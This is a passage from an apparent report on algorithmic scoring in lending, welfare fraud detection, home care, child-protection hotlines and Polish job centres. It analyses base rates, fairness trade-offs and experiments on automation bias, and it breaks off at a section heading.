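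They also used a natural experiment. American banks lend more freely in poorer areas shortly before regulators examine them under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to serve their local communities. If an approaching examination leads a bank to make ten extra loans and three of them default, applicants near the cut-off have a default risk of about 30 per cent. The actual figures were 6.9 per cent for minority borrowers and 6.3 per cent for others. This method can estimate the risk only for applicants close to the cut-off, not for those far below it.

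The most direct way to check the score for applicants below the cut-off is to lend to some of them, chosen at random. Suppose, as earlier, that the lender gains 100 on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default. If these applicants' true risk of default was 12 per cent, 500 loans would lose an expected 10,000. If the score was wrong and their true risk was 8 per cent, the lender would earn an expected 10,000 and find out that it had been refusing good customers. Five hundred loans would estimate the risk to within about three percentage points, just enough to tell the two cases apart.

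Welfare agencies have the same problem with fraud, because they find irregularities only among the people they investigate. Rotterdam used a model to select welfare recipients for investigation between 2017 and 2021. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model and its training data, which came from past investigations. Some of those investigations were random, while others followed anonymous tips or targeted a certain group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. If tips uncover more fraud than targeted checks do, and more of the tips concern women, the model will link women with fraud even if men and women cheat equally often.

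The selection left some groups out almost completely. The training data contained 52 recipients under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have contained about 880. Age was still by far the most important variable in the model, and being young raised a person's score. The city also retrained the model every year on data that included the cases it had selected, so a mistaken suspicion could influence the next year's model.

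### How predictable a life is

Complete and accurate records would still leave some errors. The best-known test of this is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. They gave 160 research teams data on several thousand American families, with thousands of facts about each child from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and a parent losing a job. The best models had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other outcomes, little better than a simple model with four variables.

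Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), they distinguish between errors that a better model or more data could remove and errors that come from things the survey did not measure, including events after it. They conclude that researchers should expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict, even with large datasets and complex models.

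A good model can still have a low R². If half of all borrowers have a 5 per cent risk of default and the other half have a 25 per cent risk, a lender who knows exactly which half each borrower is in would still get an R² of only 0.08, because the lender cannot tell which quarter of the high-risk borrowers will default. For a yes-or-no outcome, R² mostly reflects how widely people's true risks vary.

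Results since 2020 vary with the outcome being predicted. The German model of long-term unemployment reached an R² of 0.15, while Albanesi and Vamossy reached an AUC of about 0.91 for consumer default. Default is easier to predict partly because it persists. In their data, 85 per cent of people in default in one quarter were still in default in the next. A model can therefore score well by identifying people who are already in default. Predicting a first default is harder, and Blattner and Nelson found much of the unexplained gap between groups in those predictions.

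### When the event is rare

Even a fraud detection tool that works exactly as its makers claim can flag more honest people than fraudsters when fraud is rare. If 1 per cent of 100,000 benefit claimants commit fraud, a tool that catches 80 per cent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest claimants will flag 800 fraudsters and 4,950 honest people.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
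|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |

Only 14 per cent of the 5,750 people flagged have committed fraud. An official who hears that the tool catches four fraudsters out of five may assume that four out of five flagged people are fraudsters, but that is a different proportion. The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = c × p / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

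where p is the share of claimants who commit fraud, c the share of fraudsters whom the tool flags, and f the share of honest people whom it flags. For half of the flags to be correct at p = 1 per cent, the tool could flag no more than about 0.8 per cent of honest claimants. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. This tool classifies about 95 per cent of claimants correctly, but an agency that never flagged anyone would be right 99 per cent of the time.

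A flag is much more likely to be correct when the event is common. Rotterdam found some irregularity in about 21 per cent of the welfare recipients it investigated at random. At that rate, about 81 per cent of the same hypothetical tool's flags would be correct.

Rotterdam's actual model was much weaker. According to internal documents that Lighthouse Reports obtained, it was only 50 per cent better than random selection at finding irregularities. If that means flagged people were 50 per cent more likely to have an irregularity, about 32 per cent of them would have one, and two out of three investigations would find nothing. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the model's results for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". The 21 per cent also includes people who broke a rule by accident, so deliberate fraud must be less common. Some investigations involved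 home visits in which officials reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

### The same person, different answers

Home-care scores need no forecast, but they do have to measure need reliably, and different tools can disagree about the same person.

Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, pays for help with dressing, eating and moving around at home. The states decide who qualifies, subject to a federal requirement. Upturn, a research and advocacy group, asked all 50 states for documents about the algorithms they use. Fewer than half supplied any, and Upturn obtained the algorithms themselves for only five states. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) reports that these five algorithms gave significantly different results when assessing the same person against the same federal requirement.

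If the requirement has one correct meaning, at least one of those states must be wrong about that person. A consultant who worked on Nebraska's algorithm doubted that it does, saying in minutes that Upturn obtained that "the idea of… eligibility being clear cut is a myth". The consultants also offered to adjust the algorithm so that fewer current recipients would qualify. Measurement error is then hard to separate from budget policy, because a state that wants to spend less can move the cut-off and call the result a more accurate assessment.

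Missouri published a draft algorithm in 2018, and an audit by Upturn and other groups projected that it would end support for more than half of the people then receiving it. The state's revised version removed far fewer people. The five states are not a representative sample, since they are the ones whose algorithms became available. Osman and colleagues also campaign for universal home care and reject a fairer algorithm as the solution. But Missouri's revision shows that a change in the rules can matter more to applicants than any difference in their health.

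Measurement also depends on who fills in the form. Rotterdam's model used caseworkers' comments on matters such as a person's attitude and physical appearance. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have a comment on their attitude, and in one profile that Lighthouse Reports tested, the missing comment raised the score slightly. Many recipients had the code 0 in the field for spoken language. The city admitted it did not know what the code meant, but people with that code were more likely than average to receive a high score.

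### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Errors are more unfair when they fall mainly on certain groups. Rotterdam's model scored each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by running 315 facts about them through 500 decision trees. The city ranked recipients by score and referred the top tenth for investigation, about 1,000 people in an average year.

Lighthouse Reports tested the model in two ways. The simple test compared the scores of existing groups, such as parents and people without children. For the controlled test, the journalists ran two copies of the data through the model that differed in only one characteristic. For example, everyone was a woman in the first copy and a man in the second.

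In the controlled test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to reach the high-risk group, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as those with good Dutch. Parents made up 1.7 times their expected share of the high-risk group in the simple test, but the ratio for having one child was only 1.09 in the controlled test. Most of the difference for parents therefore came from other characteristics common among parents. Disadvantages also added up, so that a migrant mother with several high-risk characteristics was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man with the opposite ones.

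These figures show that the model rated some groups as higher risk than others, but not whether it made more errors about them. The journalists had no data on who had broken the rules, so they could not compare wrongful flags between men and women. If one group did have more irregularities, an accurate model would flag it more often. Changing one characteristic at a time can also produce unrealistic profiles, such as a pensioner with a small child, for which the model may give odd results. Rotterdam nevertheless accepted the findings overall. It had found bias in its own tests, changed the variables four times, and suspended the model in 2021.

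Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check, to select welfare applications for closer examination. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, the city limited the model to 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age. An early version still wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, so the developers changed the weights of cases in the training data, which reduced the difference in tests. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned it after spending roughly 500,000 euros.

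### Why fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam's developers could not have satisfied every reasonable definition of fairness, even with better data. The conflict between definitions became widely known through COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as White defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups have different base rates, meaning that the predicted event happens to a larger share of one group than the other.

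For example, a hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and refuses 60 per cent of future defaulters in both.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 100 |
| Would repay | 800 | 900 |
| Refused, would default | 120 | 60 |
| Refused, would repay | 120 | 60 |
| Share of refusals that prevent a default | 50% | 50% |
| Share of good payers refused | 15% | 6.7% |

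In each group, half of the people refused would have defaulted, but someone who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused in group X as in group Y. The lender could make those rates equal by refusing 135 people in group Y who would repay, instead of 60. If it still refused 60 defaulters there, only 31 per cent of the people refused in group Y would have defaulted, compared with 50 per cent in group X.

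The conflict follows from the definitions. Rearranging the formula for rare events gives

f = c × (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − v) / v)

In lending terms, p is the share of applicants who would default, c is the share of defaulters refused, f is the share of good payers refused, and v is the share of refusals that prevent a default. If p differs between two groups, c, f and v cannot all be the same for both groups unless the lender refuses no defaulters or makes no wrongful refusals. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. Another definition of fairness requires the lender to refuse equal shares of both groups. The lender in the table fails this test too, since it refuses 24 per cent of group X and 12 per cent of group Y.

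Real credit scores show the same conflict. Bakker and colleagues found that, among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 per cent of Black people and 47 per cent of White people fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next four years. By this measure, the scores of Black borrowers are too high. But among people who did not later fall that far behind, Black people had received lower scores than White people, so by this second measure their scores are too low. In an earlier version of the study, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) describe these as "opposing results" from two definitions of bias.

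Correcting the first bias would make the second worse. If the score included the predictive information in a person's race, the average score gap between Black and White Americans would grow from about 100 points to about 130. The researchers conclude that removing both biases requires smaller differences in late payment itself. A scoring company cannot reduce those differences. Income and wealth account for at most about a third of them, and where someone grew up also has a substantial effect.

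Base rates in official records can also be wrong. Recorded irregularities, like arrests, depend partly on where officials look, and a fairness measure based on those records will count the resulting differences as real.

### The case for using the models anyway

The arithmetic applies to any set of yes-or-no decisions, whoever makes them. A caseworker who refuses 60 per cent of future defaulters in both groups, and whose refusals are right half the time in both, produces the same table. The conflict between fairness measures is therefore no reason to prefer a caseworker to a model. Because the measures conflict, someone has to decide which error matters most. With a model, they can set that priority openly and check whether the decisions follow it.

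More accurate predictions can also reduce errors in every group, even if the groups remain unequal. In Albanesi and Vamossy's data, 44 per cent of borrowers whom the conventional score classed as subprime, the second-riskiest of five categories, went on to default. The new model moved 22 per cent of these borrowers up one category, and only 17 per cent of those it moved defaulted. Low-income people who did not default would gain about six percentiles, or roughly 33 points on the conventional score. Some of them may be paying more for credit, or going without it, because of errors that a lender could correct.

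Models are also easier to test than caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports could change everyone's recorded gender and run Rotterdam's model again, but a caseworker can't forget a case and assess it afresh with one detail changed. Testing a model this way requires access, though, and of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam gave them the model, code and documents they needed.

The argument is stronger for lending than for fraud checks. A better credit-scoring model can make loans available to people whom an older one would exclude, whereas a fraud flag can only burden an honest recipient. An agency whose model barely improves on chance could select people for investigation at random instead. Random selection would spread the burden evenly and show how common irregularities are, as Rotterdam's random checks did.

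## Automation bias and how to test for it

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than its reliability warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission by acting on wrong output, such as when a caseworker stops a benefit because the system flagged a discrepancy, although payslips in the file explain it. An operator makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the system also missed, such as when a loan officer barely checks a payslip because the applicant's score is good, and doesn't notice that it is forged.

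Much of the early research on automation bias concerned pilots, who can check an automated warning against a gauge. The bias is harder to recognise in lending because a loan officer has no instrument that shows whether an applicant will repay. The EU's AI Act nevertheless mentions automation bias in its rules on human oversight.

### Behaviour that looks like automation bias

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes automation bias as following a recommendation despite available information that would show it to be wrong. An operator can also follow a wrong score without being biased. If a score is right in nine out of ten similar cases and nothing in the file contradicts it, a sensible operator will follow it and be wrong in the tenth. Operators may also follow a score they distrust, because they are short of time or because managers expect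 it. They have not overrated the score, though the applicant still gets the same wrong decision.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number already seen, whatever its source. A loan officer who would have estimated a 10 per cent risk of default may say 25 per cent after hearing a colleague guess 30. If the 30 per cent came from a computer, her answer could look like automation bias. Researchers can separate the two by giving everyone the same advice but telling some people it comes from a computer and others that it comes from a person.

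People also defer to official recommendations that contain human mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Bushway and colleagues' 2012 study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated the recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discounted those that were mistakenly high.

Selective adherence means following a score when it agrees with one's prior belief or stereotype and discounting it otherwise. Suppose a loan officer choosing between a German and an Italian applicant picks the German 70 per cent of the time without advice, 80 per cent of the time when advised to pick the German, and 60 per cent of the time when advised to pick the Italian. The officer follows the pro-German advice 80 per cent of the time and the pro-Italian advice only 40 per cent of the time, but each shifts the choice by 10 percentage points,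 so the officer's existing preference explains the whole difference. To demonstrate selective adherence, a study has to show that advice shifts people's choices more when it agrees with their prior belief or stereotype than when it contradicts it.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a tool's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, often after seeing the tool make a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people knowingly gave up accuracy to gain some control over the result. They note that research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do, which is also what a credit score provides, while much of the research on automation bias concerns tasks whose answers can be checked, such as finding a fault in a machine.

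### Why the rate of agreement proves little

An invented example shows what a test has to measure. A tool recommends approval or refusal in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 200. Without the tool, operators make errors in 30 per cent of cases, both where its recommendation would have been right and where it would have been wrong. With the tool, they make errors in 60 per cent of the 200 cases where it is wrong and in 10 per cent of the other 800.

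| | Tool wrong (200 cases) | Tool right (800 cases) | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without the tool | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Errors with the tool | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Change | +60 | −160 | −100 |

The tool reduces errors by a third overall, but it causes 60 extra errors in the cases where it is wrong. Staff can therefore show automation bias even when a tool has a net benefit. An agency that looked only at the total would miss the 60 people who would have received the right decision without the tool.

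These operators agree with the tool in 840 cases, following 720 correct recommendations and 120 wrong ones. A second team could also agree with it in 840 cases by following all 800 correct recommendations and only 40 wrong ones. Both teams have an agreement rate of 84 per cent, but the first makes 200 errors and the second makes 40. The first team does no better than the tool alone, because it corrects 80 of the tool's mistakes but overrides 80 of its correct recommendations.

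A formula separates the harm from the benefit:

change in error rate = e × B − (1 − e) × G

Here e is the share of cases where the tool is wrong, B is the rise in the operators' error rate in those cases, and G is the fall in their error rate in all other cases. In the example, the overall error rate changes by 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.10, a fall of 10 percentage points. If the operators behaved in the same way with a worse tool, it would increase their overall error rate once e exceeded G / (B + G), which is 40 per cent.

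To estimate B, researchers need cases where they know the tool is wrong, and they need comparable operators who decide those cases without it. Without this comparison group, researchers might blame the tool for all 120 errors in the first column, although the operators would have made 60 of them anyway.

Even then, a positive B does not prove that operators gave the tool too much weight. The tool in the example is right 80 per cent of the time and the operators only 70 per cent. If nothing in the files indicated whether the tool or the operator was right in a particular case, the operators would do best to follow the tool every time. They would repeat all 200 of its errors, 140 more than they would have made in those cases without it, but would make no errors in the other 800. To call their reliance unjustified, a researcher must also show that they had evidence that should have led them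 to reject the tool's answer.

### The flight simulations

*Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, describes an experiment in which participants always had such evidence. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and also had to press the right button when gauges entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. The flights included 100 such events in total.

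Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Anyone who followed the aid when the gauges contradicted it was therefore acting against better evidence.

The table shows the average number of events each group handled correctly. The last figure for unaided students in the row for wrong instructions can be calculated from their other averages.

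| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student obeyed none of them, and 23 per cent obeyed all six. The aid still raised the overall score, because it was right so often.

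The journal article *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) appears to describe the same experiment, but according to its abstract, participants without automation did better. That matches the results for events where the aid failed, but not the overall results.

On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Asking them how much they trusted it would therefore have given little warning of how often they would follow its mistakes. Those who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

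In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction or telling students during training that they must check every instruction. Students who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

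Working in pairs failed, which is a warning for institutions that rely on a second person's check, such as the delegate's in Australia's home-care system. The comparison is imperfect, because the second student was doing multiplication problems at the same time, while a delegate reads the file separately and doesn't have to monitor an aircraft.

### Dutch officials

Skitka's experiments do not show whether people would have deferred just as much to a human assistant. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested this in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction and warning signs from other sources that it might be wrong. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

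In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result. It also varied whether the prediction matched a stereotype about the person's social group. Participants followed matching predictions more often, both from the algorithm and from the expert.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm that discriminated against some families. These civil servants also gave the algorithm no special weight, but they did not follow predictions more often when these matched a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no results from similar officials before the scandal for comparison.

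These findings count against the idea that a computer's advice has special authority. They do not show that officials check that advice carefully, since people could accept an algorithm's mistakes as readily as an expert's.

### Estimating the risk of real loans

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, used real loans with known outcomes. They trained a model to predict default (AUC 0.71) with data on 206,913 loans that the American company Lending Club issued in 2015. They then recruited 732 members of the public online, rather than loan officers, to estimate the risk of default for 40 loans each, in steps of 10 percentage points, with a bonus for accurate estimates.

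One group saw only the loan details, and another also saw the model's prediction. A third group saw the prediction already filled in as the default answer, which they could change. A fourth group made an estimate first and could revise it after seeing the prediction. A fifth group saw the prediction with an explanation, and a sixth saw the prediction and, after each answer, the loan's actual outcome.

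Green and Chen measured the model's influence as

influence = (p − b) / (r − b)

where p is a participant's estimate, r the model's prediction, and b the average estimate of people who did not see the prediction. Suppose people without the model estimate a 20 per cent risk and the model predicts 60 per cent. A participant who sees the prediction and answers 50 per cent has an influence score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the participant ignored the model, and 1 means complete reliance on it. For the group that answered twice, b was each person's own first estimate.

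Showing participants the model's prediction reliably improved their accuracy in every format except the one with feedback on outcomes. Results were best, both for loans and in a parallel task about bail, when participants made their own estimate first. This also limits anchoring on the model's number, because they have already formed a view. But in every condition, participants were poor at judging their own accuracy and the model's, and they did not adjust their reliance on the model to how well it performed.

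That finding is weaker evidence of automation bias than it may seem. Participants saw the same seven facts the model used, such as income and credit score, so they had no independent information to help them catch its mistakes. A default also does not prove that a low risk estimate was wrong. A loan officer who has spoken to the applicant or her employer may be better placed to notice an error.

Some participants said they followed the model in most cases, while others said they used it as a starting point, consulted it only when unsure, or ignored it. An average influence score can therefore hide the difference between people who copy the model and people who never use it.

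A score can also change a decision without changing the operator's estimate of the risk. Green and Chen warn in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020) that showing risk scores to public servants could lead to unjust shifts in policy without democratic debate. If an accurate score draws officials' attention to risk, and they start to refuse loans to people whom a public programme is meant to help, they may have changed the purpose of the programme.

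### The experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs.

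The applicants were real people. For the banking half of the experiment, they had already received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. The bankers earned the amount that one of their chosen applicants had repaid. The human resources professionals earned more if one of their chosen applicants had done well in an arithmetic test.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that included both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

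Participants chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55 per cent of the time, even when the grades were two points apart. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Summarising these results at a conference, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues said that overseers followed AI advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased.

This figure is a poor measure of obedience, because tossing a coin to choose between two people would match the advice half the time. Someone who followed the advice in one choice out of ten and tossed a coin for the rest would match it 55 per cent of the time. The professionals also had their own preferences, such as for better-educated applicants, which would sometimes have led them to the model's choice without any advice.

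The advice had a small effect on individual choices, but it was enough to change which groups gained and lost. Participants without AI slightly favoured women over men with similar characteristics. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

The bad advice was unfair rather than inaccurate, so the equal rates may not mean that participants could not tell good advice from bad. In banking, the researchers measured accuracy at 91.7 per cent for the generic model and 84.5 per cent for the fair one, although they had data on only 528 applicants and warned that they might have overestimated how well the models would work on new applicants. Most participants would have earned more by always following either model than by making their own choices. A participant who cared only about earnings had no reason to reject the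 generic model's advice for being discriminatory.

Participants are also unlikely to have missed the bias, because the researchers had told them about it. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. The two models may also have favoured the same applicant in many pairs, since both used age, education, income and interview scores. The agreement rates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

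Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Their strongest evidence is that participants earned no more with AI than without it, although most would have earned more by following its advice. But the experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so the professionals might have been just as unwilling to take advice from a colleague.

They also conclude that participants followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched their preferences, which suggests selective adherence. But their analysis found that personal preferences affected choices by about the same amount with and without AI. People can agree more often with advice they like without giving it more weight, as with the officer choosing between a German and an Italian applicant.

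The Centre's summaries emphasise different findings. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" and did so in line with their discriminatory preferences. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that overseers were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both statements fit an agreement rate of 55 per cent, but someone who read only the 2025 summary could easily conclude that professionals do whatever the AI recommends.

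### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how trained staff treat wrong scores in real cases. Call workers on the county's child-maltreatment hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child will be taken into care or that someone will report the family again. If the predicted risk of being taken into care is high enough, the software marks the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

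The fault caused database searches to return zeros for some facts about the families, so the scores staff saw often differed from those the model should have produced. A later version of the hotline study, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova and also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed and correct scores for 10,946 reports. The displayed score was too low in about 53 per cent of cases, too high in 24 per cent and exactly right in 22 per cent, but most of the errors were small.

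Staff took some account of the tool. After it was introduced, the share of reports they investigated rose from 65 to 77 per cent among those that deserved a mandatory flag under the correct score, and fell from 61 to 49 per cent among the others.

The evidence on errors of omission is reassuring. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had a mandatory flag, 1,958 appeared without one. Staff investigated these at about the same rate as reports that had the flag. The 2020 version of the study found a similar pattern among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15. Staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, but about 30 per cent of the others. Among the investigated families in that range, more than half of those with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. The extra investigations therefore seem to have been warranted.

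The evidence on errors of commission is less clear. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff investigated 66 per cent of all reports with a mandatory flag but only 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. The difference suggests that staff noticed some of the mistakes. But testing whether the flag misled them requires comparing wrongly flagged reports with similar reports that had no flag.

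The later version makes that comparison and finds that staff investigated wrongly flagged reports more often, and that these investigations less often led to services or a reopened case. But there were only 41 such reports, and the difference in investigation rates was not statistically significant by the researchers' standard. Fogliato and colleagues call the result a hint that the flag caused errors of commission. The need for a supervisor's approval may have contributed, because it gave staff a reason to investigate even when they doubted the score.

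The fault did not affect families at random, so those whose scores were too low may have differed in ways that would have led staff to investigate them anyway. The researchers could not reproduce the fault for reports from before August 2016, so they had no matching group of workers who handled the same kinds of cases without a score. They can show that staff did not follow the displayed scores blindly, but not exactly how many errors the scores caused.

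In this study, a displayed score counted as wrong only if it differed from what the model would have calculated with the right data, even though that calculation could itself misjudge a family. Staff had heard the call and could still see the original records, so they could find the facts that the software had replaced with zeros. Many had also made these decisions for years before the tool existed. The study therefore provides less evidence about whether workers can spot a mistake when the data are correct but the model weighs them badly.

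Staff discretion also narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates. After the tool's introduction, workers investigated 62 per cent of reports involving Black children and 53 per cent of other reports. If the county had investigated the same number of reports strictly in order of the displayed scores, the rates would have been 66 and 51 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the score more readily for one group than for the other; the gap was smaller because workers also used other information.

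### What the reviews add

The contrast between students who obeyed a faulty aid and call workers who resisted wrong scores fits a pattern in a recent review. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, made decisions in which they had no expertise or stake. In all four studies that did not find the bias, experts did tasks that suited their work. Three of the nine also had experts doing realistic tasks, but their evidence of bias was much weaker.

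The survey suggests that many earlier participants had little incentive to check the advice. This is a reasonable explanation for people who earn more by working quickly, but it does not fully explain Green and Chen's results, since they paid bonuses for accuracy. The survey's count is also rough. It divides the nine positive studies into groups of five, two and three, which add up to ten, and it does not account for each study's size or whether it had an unaided group.

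The reviews also disagree about which tasks carry the greatest risk. The survey found that most studies with automation bias involved forecasts, and it suggests that people rely on a tool more when the task is difficult. De-Arteaga and colleagues associate forecasts with algorithm aversion. Since a credit score is a forecast, the survey suggests that staff will rely on it too much, while De-Arteaga and colleagues' account suggests that they will rely on it too little.

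The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research on automation bias ranging from early work by Skitka's group to a study of national security decisions. Results may not carry over easily between such different settings. Experts in realistic studies often know more than online participants, but they may also have more information to check the advice against, as the call workers did. A loan officer with 20 years' experience who sees only a score on the screen lacks that information.

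## Why staff follow scores they are free to reject

An operator can read a file carefully, conclude that the score is probably wrong and follow it anyway, because her employer has made disagreeing slow, risky or pointless.

Staff have formal freedom to reject a score if the rules and software allow it. They have practical freedom if they also have the time, evidence and knowledge to judge the score, and can reject it without harming their own position. Staff always have formal freedom to reject an advisory score, but those in Poland's job centres had very little practical freedom to do so.

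### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". The labour ministry presented it as an objective replacement for staff's subjective judgement. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe a questionnaire with 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, including age, sex, education, disability and length of unemployment. A counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview.

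According to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025), the software gave each answer or combination of answers 0 to 8 points, with more points for people it rated as less employable. It sorted the points into two measures, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return to the labour market", multiplied these by coefficients, and compared the result with fixed cut-offs.

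Counsellors asked open questions but had to choose the answers from fixed lists, which the ministry advised them not to show to the unemployed person. The list for the question about what made it difficult to take up work had 22 answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them.

The table shows what each profile meant for the person. The shares come from HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018).

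| Profile | Share of unemployed people | Help they could apply for |
|---|---|---|
| I (most employable) | 2% | Job placement and some other support, such as a grant to start a business; profile II services only in justified cases |
| II | 65% | The widest range, including careers advice, training and subsidised jobs |
| III (least employable) | 33% | No regular programmes; only optional or outsourced ones, which were hardly available |

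People could not appeal against their profile. In practice, most of those in profile III had no programme to apply for.

The statute, as the Polish Constitutional Tribunal quoted it, defined a profile as the range of help appropriate to a person's needs. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had adjusted the formula to put 20 per cent of people in profile I, 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in profile III, and that in 2015 it changed these targets to 15, 70 and 15 per cent. The actual shares differed considerably, but the targets show that the ministry was also dividing up a budget. A counsellor who thought someone belonged in another profile was therefore not necessarily correcting a measurement error.

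### How often counsellors changed a profile

Counsellors could replace the profile that the software proposed, but rarely did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite a 2015 ministry letter to job centre directors reporting that counsellors had changed 0.58 per cent of all profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts the share at just under 1 per cent, based on early statistics. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur give a looser figure of below 4 per cent, taken from Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), which also drew on ministry reports for 2015 and 2016. These figures are compatible, and even the highest means that counsellors accepted more than 96 per cent of profiles.

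The ministry's letter also reported that 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, which means many knew how to do it. In 2014, there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. At a rate of 0.58 per cent, a counsellor who profiled that many people would change one or two profiles.

It is hard to explain the low rate by counsellors' confidence in the tool. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The 2022 study also found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. The low rate does not, however, measure how many wrong profiles counsellors let through.

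### Policy, organisation, profession and technology

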